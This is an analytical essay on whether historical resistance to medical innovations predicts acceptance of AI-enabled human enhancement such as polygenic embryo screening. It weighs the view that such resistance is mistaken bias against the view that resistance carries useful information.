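# Historical resistance to medical innovations as a guide to the politics of AI-enabled human enhancement

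## What is being compared: four medical innovations and AI-enabled enhancement

Immunization, anesthesia, contraception and organ transplantation are ordinary medicine today. All four met opposition when they were new, and people who write about human enhancement often treat that history as evidence. Human enhancement is, roughly, the use of technology to give people abilities or advantages beyond the cure of disease. Some of it now depends on artificial intelligence. Companies use machine learning to score embryos, and brain implants use it to decode signals from neurons. Defenders of these technologies reason that people resisted earlier interventions in the body but came to accept them, and will accept enhancement too.

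### The argument from history

The journalist Ronald Bailey gave a full version of this argument in *From Yuck to Yippee*, a Reason essay on the 2010 Nobel Prize awarded to Robert Edwards for in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which eggs are fertilized outside the body. In 1969 a majority of Americans told the Harris polling firm that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". One month after the first such baby was born in 1978, Gallup found that 60 percent approved. Bailey described a similar shift in opinion on contraception and artificial insemination. He predicted that sometime this century the public would also embrace the genetic improvement of children, once it becomes safe and effective.

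In 2025, Kian Sadeghi, the founder of the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics, used the same reasoning to sell a product. In a launch video, which two bioethicists quote in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, he reminded would-be parents that IVF once carried a stigma and now accounts for one in 50 people conceived in the United States. "The same is true with genetic optimization," he added.

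This argument contains two claims, a forecast that resistance to enhancement will fade and a judgment that the resistance is mistaken. Bailey joined them in one sentence of an earlier Reason column, *Should "Moral Vertigo" Make Biotech Fall Over?*, calling the public's first disgust at new technologies a "very fallible and highly changeable" guide to moral choices. The column was a reply to the philosopher Michael Sandel, who had written that the genomic revolution induces a kind of moral vertigo. If disgust is changeable, the forecast gains support. But a change of mind does not show whether the first reaction was wrong, because people sometimes abandon a correct view for a wrong one.

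In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) wrote that biological inventions tend to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual" supported by unquestioned belief and prejudice. His example was milk. Drinking the secretion of another species ought to seem indecent, but it seems so natural that milking a cow by electricity strikes people as slightly improper. On this account, people stop objecting because they get used to the invention, and their acceptance is no better reasoned than their disgust was.

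Leon Kass, the bioethicist whose *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998) called for a ban on human cloning, also granted part of the forecast, writing that people now calmly accept some of yesterday's repugnances, though "not always for the better". The economist Bryan Caplan, quoting the line in Econlib (2009), called it quite an admission, since it implies that acceptance was sometimes for the better, and he listed many examples, including vaccination, dissection and interracial marriage. Caplan's examples refute the view that disgust always tracks a real wrong, but Kass had already rejected that view. Their remaining disagreement is about how often disgust is right, and in which cases.

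The judgment can also be true even if the forecast is false. For example, someone may think that refusing vaccines is a mistake and still expect some people to keep refusing them, as they have for more than two centuries.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Testing the forecast requires knowing how often resisted innovations later won acceptance, counting the failures that hardly anyone remembers. Testing the judgment requires knowing what the objectors said and whether it was true, or at least reasonable given what anyone could know at the time.

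Opponents of enhancement have their own precedent in eugenics, the movement to improve the inborn qualities of populations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Many governments and scientists accepted eugenic sterilization in the early twentieth century, and later generations condemned it, so acceptance can be wrong and can be withdrawn. But eugenics is an awkward guide too. Moeller and Andres Porras (2025), in *Human enhancement, past and present*, point out that eugenics has little in common with slowing the aging of adults or linking a brain to a computer. They also cite the historian Diane Paul's warning against one-to-one analogies between past and present. Her warning applies equally to the analogy with vaccines.

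### The four innovations

Smallpox inoculation, or variolation, meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with material from a smallpox patient, which usually caused a milder case and later immunity. People in parts of Asia and Africa had long practiced it when it reached Britain and Boston in 1721, and many physicians and some clergymen there opposed it. Edward Jenner's vaccination of 1796 used cowpox instead, which protects against smallpox without causing it. Cartoonists mocked vaccination, and organized opposition grew in the nineteenth century after governments made it compulsory.

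Anesthesia kept surgical patients from feeling pain. At first they inhaled ether, which the dentist William Morton demonstrated publicly in Boston in October 1846, and from 1847 also chloroform. Some surgeons and dentists doubted that anesthesia was safe or thought pain was useful, and some critics objected on religious grounds to its use in childbirth, although how many did so is disputed.

Contraception prevents pregnancy in healthy people. Barrier methods are centuries old. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the birth control pill, which suppresses ovulation with hormones, in 1960. Churches and legislators led the opposition to contraception, and under the Comstock Act of 1873, Americans who trafficked in contraceptives could be sentenced to up to five years of hard labor.

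Organ transplantation replaces a failed organ with a working one from a living or dead donor. Surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954, and Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in Cape Town on December 3, 1967. Some critics called Barnard a butcher. Doctors, lawyers and religious authorities argued over brain death, the idea that a person is dead once the brain has irreversibly stopped working, even if machines keep the heart and lungs going.

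### What counts as enhancement

In everyday speech, "human enhancement" covers many practices that the ethical literature rarely discusses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*. Philosophers use the term more narrowly. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) count a technological intervention as an enhancement if it improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what is considered normal, or if it gives the person a capability that normal people lack. Moeller and Andres Porras instead define enhancement as going beyond the traditional scope of therapeutic medicine.

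How enhancement is defined matters for the historical comparison. A vaccine belongs to traditional medicine, yet it gives a healthy person an immunity that nobody has by nature, so Erler and Müller class the COVID-19 vaccines as "therapeutic enhancements", a hybrid of therapy and enhancement. Smallpox vaccination fits the same description, and arguably so does the pill, since it treats no disease and gives a control over fertility that the unaided body lacks. On their definition, two of the four precedents are therefore partly enhancements, whereas a kidney transplant is therapy on any definition. Whether the distinction matters morally is a separate dispute. The comparison can define an enhancement by its purpose, as an intervention meant to raise a capacity beyond what treating a disease or injury requires. An enhancement is AI-enabled if its design, prediction or operation depends on AI.

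Embryo scoring depends on AI for prediction. In polygenic embryo screening, a laboratory ranks IVF embryos by scores that add up many small genetic effects on a disease or trait. Genomic Prediction, which brought the first such test to market in 2019, builds its predictors with machine learning, according to a co-founder in WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo*. A score for heart disease is meant for prevention, but a sample report card on Nucleus's website, described in *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026), includes the entry "IQ: +2 points". The test affects which embryo the parents choose to implant but does not alter the embryo itself. The bioethicists in Scientific American doubt that it can deliver what Nucleus promises for such traits. If they are right, the test is meant to enhance but fails to, as many earlier medical innovations did.

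An implanted brain-computer interface depends on AI. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and algorithms translate the recorded activity into commands, so that a person with paralysis can control a tablet, a wheelchair or a robotic arm by thought. Erler and Müller regard this use as another hybrid, because it aims to restore an ordinary ability by means of one that no one ordinarily has. An implant that let a healthy person concentrate for longer would be purely an enhancement. The existing devices they cite for healthy users are headsets that read brain activity from outside the skull, including a headband that some Chinese schools tried out to monitor pupils' attention.

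AI assistants are a doubtful case of enhancement. A calculator gives the right answer without making its user better at multiplication, and Erler and Müller suspect that software that recommends an investment or a diagnosis is likewise a tool. They coined "intellectual augmentation" for all aids that improve decisions or mental performance, whether or not they change the person. Some philosophers would count a device as part of its user's mind if it is always at hand and the user trusts it more or less automatically, but Erler and Müller treat that thesis as controversial. They also discuss a proposal for an assistant that would question its user's moral reasoning. Such an assistant is more plausibly an enhancement than one that supplies the answer, because the user may reason better afterwards even when not using it.

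### Four meanings of acceptance

Resistance includes private refusal, organized protest, professional opposition and legal restriction. Acceptance may mean legal permission, professional endorsement, widespread use or moral approval, and a practice can have one of these without the others. For example, the FDA ruled only on safety when it approved the pill. "We had no choice as to the morality that might be involved," an official told The New York Times, as quoted in Bailey's *Yuck to Yippee* essay in Reason.

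Polygenic embryo screening is legal in the United States, and companies sell it openly. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a Heritage Foundation paper that urges Congress to act, describes federal oversight as fragmented. Britain, Germany and France ban the practice, though with loopholes, according to Live Science (2026).

The screening lacks professional endorsement. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should offer it only in supervised research, not as a reproductive service (ASRM, 2025). It is also not widely used, partly because of its price. D'Agostino reports that the company Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000.

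Moral approval is harder to gauge. In a US survey reported by the Progress Educational Trust, 58 percent had no moral objection to choosing embryos by polygenic score. In a 2025 poll for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, four in five voters had at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening (*Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, 2025). Both results can be true, since a person may have concerns about a practice without thinking it wrong. Wording also affects the results of such polls considerably. Bailey's column on moral vertigo mentions two surveys on stem cell research, one from a lobby group that put public support at more than two-thirds and one from Catholic bishops that put it at 24 percent.

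What people approve of also differs from what they would do. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 735 American adults which attributes they would test embryos for, and 79 percent were willing to test for heart disease, compared with 65 percent for low IQ. They gave another 732 people genetic information about pairs of embryos and asked them to pick one from each pair. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen, and a raised chance of low IQ made it 32 points less likely. The choices were hypothetical, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026) acknowledges that the scenarios made the prediction of behavioral traits look much better than it is. Still, a poll that asks only whether people want such tests may underestimate how much they would use the results.

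Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Making a baby this way is illegal, though a startup hopes to change minds, as Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. Yet in the survey that produced the 58 percent figure, 41 percent of respondents had no moral objection to editing embryos.

A forecast that enhancement "will be accepted" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster specifies whether that means legal permission, use or public approval. In the Reason column, Bailey cites evidence of all three to support one conclusion: the pill is legal in every state, surgeons had performed nearly 50,000 heart transplants, and 83 percent of Americans favored organ donation.

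### Eight factors that might explain the difference

The four innovations did not win acceptance at the same speed. Surgeons on both sides of the Atlantic were using ether within months of Morton's demonstration, while American legislators and courts fought over contraception for about a century. If some feature of an innovation explains such differences, the forecast for enhancement depends on whether enhancement has that feature too. The same feature may bear quite differently on the judgment. A high price can slow a harmless practice, and a visible benefit can speed a harmful one, whereas harm to other people is a reason to resist however popular the practice becomes. Eight candidates are worth testing against the record:

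1. Benefit visible to the user: whether people can see for themselves that it works, as a patient who wakes from painless surgery can.
2. Harm to third parties: whether it endangers anyone else, as a person under inoculation could infect the neighbors.
3. Compulsion: whether a state, school or employer requires it.
4. Who controls and profits: whether decisions and money lie with users, doctors, companies or governments.
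5. Need for a new moral or legal concept: whether society must first redraw a basic category, as transplant surgery did with death.
6. Reversibility: whether a user can stop, as with the pill, or must live with the result, as with an edited genome.
7. Trust in the providers: whether the public believes the people who offer it and vouch for it.
8. Cost and access: whether ordinary people can get it, and whether those who cannot end up worse off.

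## The view that resistance fades and was mostly mistaken

### From surgical pain to suffering and aging

The most detailed versions of this view start from anesthesia, because almost no one today objects to painless surgery. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, wrote *Utopian Surgery* for BLTC Research in 2004 and has updated it since. The essay collects nineteenth-century objections to painless surgery and childbirth and compares them with present objections to drugs and gene therapies that would end emotional pain. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics, called labor pains a "most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". Pearce finds the same idea in commentators who fear that people would lose their humanity and dignity in a life without distress. Historians have disagreed about how common the nineteenth-century objections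 were, but Pearce's comparison depends only on how similar the arguments are.

Pearce's main claim is that both groups of critics wrongly assume only pain can do what pain does. Emotional pain warns people of danger and error. Pearce thinks a drop from great happiness to mild happiness could give the same warning, or that an implanted device could detect harm without hurting. This is conjecture, and anesthesia offers little support for it. Someone who never felt distress would have to manage without it for a whole life, whereas a surgical patient goes without pain only during an operation, while other people watch over the body.

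Pearce concedes that the doctors who urged caution about anesthesia were right that its risks were poorly understood. By his figures, chloroform directly killed about one in 2,500 people who received it in Victorian Britain, and ether about one in 15,000, compared with about one in 250,000 for surgical anesthesia in the UK today. He also grants that anesthesia suppresses consciousness and leaves patients under other people's control, whereas he expects mood enhancement to sharpen awareness and strengthen a person's control. He tentatively forecasts that people may one day forget the arguments for emotional pain as completely as they have forgotten those for surgical pain.

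In *Turning Fate into Choice*, Zeleznikow-Johnston and Adashi (2025) use the same history to criticize attitudes to aging and death. Surgeons in the 1840s called pain desirable, and in 2022 the Lancet Commission on the Value of Death declared that "it is healthy to die". They argue that in both cases physicians present a harm as a necessity and overlook what patients want. They cite a survey in which 70 percent of terminally ill people, some in their eighties, had a strong will to live. They object largely to priorities, such as the US National Institutes of Health spending less than 1 percent of its budget on basic research into aging.

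They also blame medical attitudes for the slow arrival of anesthesia, pointing out that doctors neglected nitrous oxide for about 50 years after its anesthetic properties were discovered in 1799. But neglect is different from resistance. Humphry Davy suggested in print that the gas might be useful in surgery, and according to Pearce, people then spent decades inhaling it for fun at stage shows. Even Fight Aging!'s *On Medical Community Resistance to Treating Aging*, which praises the editorial, says it is debatable how much of the delay came from resistance.

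### Pinker's advice to bioethicists

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued from the historical record that bioethicists should "get out of the way" in *The moral imperative for bioethics*, a 2015 Boston Globe op-ed that opens with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He would keep existing protections for safety and informed consent, but he objected to moratoria and red tape based on broad principles such as dignity or on speculation about the distant future.

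Pinker noted that early death and disability took 2.5 billion years of healthy life worldwide in 2010, and argued that delaying an effective treatment by even one year could kill or disable millions of people. He also argued that predictions about technology more than a few years ahead are so unreliable that policies based on them will probably do more harm than good. He listed vaccination, transfusion, anesthesia, artificial insemination, organ transplants and IVF as treatments that people once saw "as paving the road to hell".

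The philosopher Susan Dwyer (2015) accepted that if a treatable disease kills 250,000 people a year, each year of delay in treatment leads to 250,000 deaths. But she objected that Pinker gave no example of ethical scrutiny causing such a delay. His 2.5 billion years measure the harm done by disease, and how much of it bioethicists could have prevented by stepping aside is unknown.

This objection does not defeat a milder version of his advice. Fernandez Lynch (2015), in *Pinker on the “moral imperative” for bioethics*, asked whether new scientific advances might be welcome by default, unless there is strong reason to worry. Objectors would still be heard under that rule, but they would have to show that such a reason exists.

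### The argument as premises

The reasoning that these writers share can be set out as follows:

1. Objections to new interventions in the body recur in the same few forms: the intervention is unnatural, impious, dangerous or degrading.
2. Experience refuted such objections to vaccination, anesthesia and other treatments that are now ordinary.
3. People now make objections of the same forms to enhancement.
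4. Therefore these objections deserve little weight now.

Premise 2 is true of only some objections. In 1847 the New York Journal of Medicine held that pain was vital to surgery, and patients who recovered without it disproved this. But no surgical result could show whether God meant women to suffer in labor. People can stop believing that, or stop caring, even if no experience has refuted it.

Critics who called a medical innovation dangerous were often right at the time. In Xconomy's *Resistance Is Futile*, the biotechnology consultant Stewart Lyman presents the opposition to ether as a lost cause, yet he notes that early ether varied in purity and strength between batches, and that some patients died of too much anesthetic. Edward Squibb, a Navy physician, then set out to produce a pure and reliable supply, and the objection lost its force because the problem was fixed.

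There is also a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. A 2006 New York Times opinion piece, quoted at length in *Embryonic Stem Cells and Small Pox*, argued that religious and moral objections to medicine gave way once the benefits became "overwhelmingly obvious". It then acknowledged that stem cell research had not saved multitudes of lives that could be weighed against the use of embryos. Most enhancements also lack such a record. People who accept the argument would therefore be discounting the objections before anyone has the kind of experience that answered the earlier ones.

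Defenders of this view can reply that a long run of false alarms is a reason to discount the next one. That is fair if the list of alarms is complete, but a list of treatments now in ordinary use leaves out the ones that failed.

### Who makes the argument about enhancement now

In 2025 and 2026 the argument comes mostly from the embryo-screening business and its supporters, who usually cite IVF as the precedent. Sadeghi's launch video for Nucleus is one example. Another comes from Herasight, a company founded in 2023 to predict complex diseases and traits such as intelligence. In *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a 2026 article based on an interview with the co-founder Jonathan Anomaly, Soufi recalls the disputes over IVF in 1978 and over embryo testing in the 1990s and concludes that "controversy yielded to acceptance".

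In Free Radicals' *Selecting the Superman?*, Anomaly forecasts that a "preference cascade" will make embryo selection normal. In such a cascade, many people privately want something but keep quiet because they expect disapproval, until a few speak up and the rest follow. Resistance would then collapse quickly instead of fading as people get used to the practice.

The Economist endorsed embryo screening in an August 2026 leader, "In Praise of Designer-ish Babies". According to Pelliccioni's critique, *Against Designer-ish Babies* (2026), the leader answered the objection that screening is unnatural by pointing out that IVF is unnatural too. The Adam Smith Institute's *Should we look forward to designer babies?* makes a similar argument about gene editing, saying that people "started playing God long ago", when modern medicine began to save the half of all children who used to die in infancy.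 Veit (2026), in *Should Parents Genetically Engineer Their Children?*, compares the criticism of the first gene-edited babies with an argument in 2001 over whether parents should choose among IVF embryos.

These replies work against anyone who accepts IVF or modern obstetrics but objects to things just because they are unnatural, but not against Pelliccioni, who objects that selection destroys the embryos that aren't chosen and that the scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry.

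Some supporters also use Pinker's point about delay. Aporia's *Embryo Selection* argues that if doctors had waited to see how the first IVF babies fared as adults, more than 8 million babies would never have been born. This argument relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1978 knew how those children would turn out. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that, for most customers, choosing the embryo with the best longevity score gives a child one to four more years of healthy life. If that is right, delay means losing years of healthy life, even when the product also offers to raise IQ.

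### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord offer a non-historical reason to distrust resistance. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they argue that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

One of their examples is a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their own service, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

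The reversal test checks for this bias. Suppose that an average adult remembers 50 percent of a conversation a week later, and that a safe, cheap drug would raise this to 60 percent. A critic says the drug would make the world worse, because people would hold on to grudges. The test is to ask her about a drug that lowers recall to 40 percent. If she says that would be an improvement, she is consistent. If she says it would also be worse, because people would forget their promises, she has to explain why the best level happens to be so close to the present one.

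In symbols, let *V*(*m*) be the overall value of the consequences when average memory is at level *m*, let *m*₀ be today's level, and let *d* be the size of the change. The critic who rejects both drugs believes that

*V*(*m*₀ + *d*) < *V*(*m*₀) and *V*(*m*₀ − *d*) < *V*(*m*₀).

If *V* is continuous, it must then have a peak somewhere within *d* of today's level. Memory could have settled at many levels, and few of them would be peaks, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the critic bears the burden of proof, and that we should suspect bias if she can't give a good reason. They add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a peak.

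One possible reason to keep a trait at its present level is that evolution has already struck a workable balance. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size, since natural selection would have weeded out a bad ratio, but they reject it for intelligence. A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform cesarean sections. Modern life also demands far more reading and abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did. In any case, evolution favors traits that spread genes, whether or not they make people's lives go well.

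Another reason is that making the change may be too disruptive. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Smarter children might need new school curricula, and games might need to be harder. Bostrom and Ord answer that such disruption happens once, whereas the benefits of greater intelligence are permanent. But they admit that nobody can weigh all the harms and benefits exactly, and that status quo bias could distort the estimate. They devised a second test to address this problem.

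### The double reversal test

In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply. We can put numbers on the story by supposing that the poison would lower everyone's IQ by 5 points, from an average of 100 to 95, and that scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Surely people should take the therapy, which would keep the average at 100.

Years later the poison starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, the average will rise to 105. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put more poison in the water to keep it at 100. Anyone who agrees has accepted that a population at 105 is better off than one at 100, even after the disruption of getting there. Schools and games would have had to adapt in the same way if people had taken the therapy without any poison, so there is a strong initial case that the therapy would have been good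 then too.

The tests do not favor every enhancement. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to compensate. It would make sense to use growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and to stop when the cause went away.

The argument assumes a safe and affordable intervention, so it is not evidence that today's embryo scores work. It also deals only with consequences. Someone may refuse to poison the water because they think doing so is wrong in itself, without thinking that a higher average is better. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations may differ morally in this way, but doubt that the expected consequences differ enough to matter.

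Inequality is a harder objection for Bostrom and Ord to answer. If only the rich could afford an enhancement, they would ask its critics whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. But they concede that raising or lowering the welfare of people at the average increases inequality, so in this one respect the present level is better than a slightly higher or lower one. Clarke (2016) goes further, arguing that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for critics to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

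Status quo bias would help explain why resistance fades. The bias leads people to oppose a new treatment, then to defend it once it is common enough to be the status quo. Like Haldane's account of milk, this supports the forecast that resistance will fade, but it doesn't show that the early critics were wrong. A fall in deaths or pain would be better evidence against them.

### What the view predicts

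If the view is right, opposition to each innovation should have shrunk as more people used it. Moral objections should have faded along with worries about safety, and should not have returned while the treatment kept working. If most people approved of a treatment before many had used it, familiarity with its use cannot explain their approval.

Embryo screening may already be such a case. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61 percent of people in the study by Awad and colleagues were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits, although few parents have done so. If the view is right, the share who are willing should rise as companies sell more tests. But a majority is already willing, so whether medical societies and legislators change their minds may be a better test of the view.

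If this view is right, resistance also delayed real benefits. To show this for a particular treatment, a historian would need to find a period when the treatment worked and patients wanted it, but objectors kept them from getting it. A long gap between discovery and use is not enough, because ignorance, poor manufacturing or high prices could also have caused the gap.

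## The view that resistance carries information and improves what is adopted

People often end up accepting something different from what they first refused, and in those cases delay isn't a pure loss. For example, the ether that Squibb produced was purer than the ether that had worried surgeons. Some historians and social scientists therefore see resistance as a response to real losses, risks or exclusions, and a few think innovators who pay attention to it end up with something better.

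### What objectors leave unsaid

Calestous Juma, a professor of international development at Harvard, examined nearly 600 years of disputes over technology in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). According to the Belfer Center's summary of the book, he found that people usually argue about morals, health or the environment. Juma thought these concerns legitimate, but argued that unacknowledged worries about who gains and who loses often lie behind them. People suspect that a small group will take the benefits while everyone shares the risks, and they distrust the companies and public bodies in charge.

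In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, an interview published by the science academy TWAS, Juma described the resistance to coffee. Farmers first grew it in the fifteenth century, in what is now Yemen, and mosques used it to keep imams awake. Coffee then spread to the public, and coffee houses overtook mosques as the main place to meet and exchange ideas. Religious leaders began to argue that coffee was intoxicating like wine, which Islam had banned. In Juma's view, they were also worried about losing social control. The opposition failed, and when coffee reached Europe, beer and wine makers opposed it too.

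Juma inferred the clerics' motive from what they stood to lose, and some of them may have sincerely thought that coffee was like wine. But the timing supports him, because coffee had been acceptable inside the mosque.

Juma gave a second case in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Why do people resist new technologies?* For almost 400 years Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran, which would have weakened religious leaders. They slowly gave way once print seemed to strengthen their own power. If Juma is right, the rulers accepted printing because their interests changed, and they didn't need familiarity with it or a better argument.

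Juma accepted that objectors are sometimes right. He named asbestos and cigarettes as innovations that ended in tragedy, though he complained that people now judge every new technology by such cases. Because he believed a sense of exclusion drives much of the opposition, he advised innovators to bring both the likely winners and the threatened industries into the debate. He also thought working products persuade people better than rebuttals do. His advice is about getting innovations accepted, and it uses resistance to learn who has been left out much more than to find faults in the product.

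An objection can be true even if the person raising it has a hidden motive. *Of old habits and new ideas* (Popoola, 2017), a review of Juma's book, retells its account of Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current, in which Edison's side electrocuted animals to show that the current was dangerous. Edison knew that alternating current was the better technology and wanted to hold it back until he had recovered his investment in direct current, but the animals' deaths showed that it could kill.

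### Resistance as pain

In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) called resistance the "acute pain" of the innovation process. Pain makes someone who steps on a nail look at the foot, work out what is wrong and stop putting weight on it. Bauer argued that resistance similarly makes a company or a government notice a problem, reconsider its plan and change it. People who cannot feel pain tend to die early because small injuries become serious, and he thought that a project whose managers suppress resistance runs a similar risk.

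In *Towards a functional analysis of resistance* (1995), the closing chapter of the same book, Bauer added that resistance shows that something must change more reliably than it shows what is wrong. The analogy with pain holds here too, since a heart attack can hurt in the arm. Protesters may therefore be right that there is a fault even if they misdescribe it.

Bauer objected to treating resistance as an illness. Nineteenth-century physicians diagnosed bad reactions to railway travel and railway work as siderodromophobia. Bauer's chapter *Technophobia* points out that calling a reaction a phobia locates the fault in the person, so nobody looks for it in the machine. Bauer also argued that designs keep changing after people start to use them, partly because of the resistance they meet. Research on how innovations spread typically assumes that the product stays the same while the number of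 users grows, in which case resistance can only slow the spread.

Bauer tried to test the idea that resistance carries information in his doctoral thesis, *Resistance to Change* (1992). Raiffeisen, a Swiss group of small local banks, was introducing a central computer service, and in 1989 he interviewed bankers in two dozen branches and counted their criticisms of it, such as badly designed forms, slow processing and confusing printouts. If the idea is right, the branches that resisted the service should have made more criticisms. They averaged 36, compared with 25 in the branches that accepted it, but that gap could plausibly be due to chance. Among the 11 resisting branches, the profitable ones averaged 42 and the less profitable ones 23, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

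This evidence supports the view only weakly. Bauer's averages imply roughly 750 criticisms, but he reports a total of 510, so the exact figures are unreliable. Struggling branches that accepted the service also criticized it heavily, which suggests that the managers could have learned a good deal by asking willing users. Bauer wrote that showing the criticism was useful would require further evidence, since managers may acknowledge a complaint without acting on it.

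### Telling a signal from a delay

Bauer proposed comparing a project's plans at different stages and relating each change to particular acts of resistance. He warned that other causes, such as economic conditions, may explain the same changes. To count as a useful signal, a protest should also have drawn attention to a real fault, and the resulting change should have made the product safer or fairer by some measure other than the protests ending. A comparison with a place where nobody protested can help show whether engineers would have fixed the fault just as soon without the protest.

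Some protests seem only to delay a technology. Between 1975 and 1980, union members at London's national newspapers blocked computerized typesetting, and new owners introduced it about ten years later. The printers benefited by keeping their work for another decade. But unless their objections made the later system better or its terms fairer, they delayed the technology without improving it.

Nuclear power is harder to classify. According to Bauer, its opponents forced safety standards higher than the industry had ever envisaged. By 1980 a unit of nuclear electricity cost 571 percent of what it had cost in 1968, and he attributed the industry's changed economics at least partly to public scrutiny. After a referendum in 1978, Austria mothballed a plant near Vienna that had never produced any power. The protests clearly changed the technology, but whether they improved it depends on how many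 accidents the new standards prevented and how other fuels affected people's health in the meantime, which Bauer did not calculate. In medicine, the campaign for warnings about the pill is a more promising example of resistance improving what was adopted, because the risk and the remedy were both specific.

### People who stand to lose

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), a paper that shares its title with Juma's book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr explains resistance without appealing to hidden motives. Even if everyone had the same tastes, he argues, some people would still oppose an innovation that makes society richer because it can lower their own incomes. The winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but they rarely do so directly because the losers are hard to identify and their losses are hard to measure.

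Mokyr's account implies that some people who lose from a new technology will resist it harder than others. Factory owners seldom resist new machines, because they can buy them. When steam threatened the value of water mills in Lancashire, mill owners invested in steam. Skilled weavers are in a worse position, since nobody can sell one skill and buy another. Learning a new trade also gets harder with age, and although the weavers' children will adapt easily, that does not make up for the weavers' own loss.

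The market gives such people no way to say no. They can decline to buy a product, but they can't stop their neighbors from buying it, so they turn to politics. Mokyr writes society's decision on a new technology as

*G* = α*G*ₘ + β*G*ₐ + (1 − α − β)*G*ᵥ

where *G*ₘ is the decision the market would make, *G*ₐ that of an authorized body such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and *G*ᵥ the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of cases that the market and the authorized bodies decide. Losers first try to make α smaller, and then to win in whichever arena is left.

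How a decision is made seems to affect whether an innovation is adopted. In 1992, 62 percent of Americans on public water supplies had fluoridated water. The share was generally lower in western states, which tended to settle the question by referendum. It was 16 percent in California and 2 percent in Nevada. Those states may also have differed in other ways. Mokyr attributes the opposition to distrust of mass medication and big government, not to lost income.

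Juma included threats to identity and social standing among the losses that drive resistance, and he stressed what people believe they will lose. Mokyr's central cases are people who really will lose income or see their skills become worthless, and they may say so openly. The two accounts overlap in places. The Cato Institute's review of *Innovation and Its Enemies* blames the resistance to coffee on rent seeking, which is roughly the use of political power to protect one's income. That explanation would fit the European brewers well but the clerics less well, since they mainly lost influence. The accounts also differ on remedies. Juma's suggests that including people in the decision should calm many of them, whereas Mokyr's suggests that a weaver whom the factory owner consults but does not compensate will go on resisting.

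Mokyr grants that resistance can be sensible, for instance when a technology may harm people who never agreed to use it, or when a harmless first step makes a harmful later one likely. He mentions the fear that transplantation would lead to markets in organs. But he also notes that quinine was slow to reach England because Jesuits had brought it to Europe. Oliver Cromwell refused to take it, though he suffered from malaria for much of his life. This case is awkward for Bauer because Cromwell's refusal carried no information about the drug.

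### Can the view be wrong?

Bauer's view that resistance is a signal can excuse any opposition after the fact. A defender could say that Cromwell's refusal showed that English Protestants didn't trust the supplier. If the makers of a product change it after a protest, the defender can call the protest a useful signal, and if they don't, the defender can say they ignored it. If the objectors' stated reasons turn out to be false, the defender can say their real reasons were unstated. Bauer invites this criticism when he writes that analogies are neither true nor false, only more or less fruitful.

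Juma's choice of cases makes the problem worse. Popoola complains that Juma gives no reason for picking his nine innovations and leaves out the birth control pill. The omission matters because churches led the opposition to contraception, and it isn't obvious what income they stood to lose. They may have feared losing authority over family life, but one could attribute an unstated motive like that to almost any objector.

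The best reply is that much of the view can be stated as testable claims. An investigator can list the people who will lose income, skill or standing before checking who protested. The historical record could have contradicted Mokyr's claim that machine owners resist less than skilled workers. Timing can also be checked, and Juma's explanation would be doubtful if the clerics had condemned coffee while only imams were drinking it. An explanation based on losses fails for a particular case if the losers keep fighting after they have been fully compensated, or if most of the opposition comes from people with nothing at stake.

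This reply is enough to defend the claim that resistance has understandable causes, but it does not show that resistance improves anything. Any improvement has to be shown separately for each protest.

### Predictions for the medical cases

If this view is right, opposition should rise when a government or employer compels people to accept an innovation, when people distrust its providers, and when the gains are unequal. It should ease when people may refuse, when the gains are shared more widely, or when the providers become more trustworthy. Juma expected the strongest opposition where few people benefit and many bear the risk, or where the risks come at once and the benefits much later.

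Bauer's comparison of three technologies fits the prediction about compulsion. Resistance was strongest to nuclear power, which a country more or less has to accept or reject as a whole, and weakest to computers, which people could use for some tasks and not for others. However, a reactor accident can do far more damage than a computer, so freedom of choice may not explain the difference.

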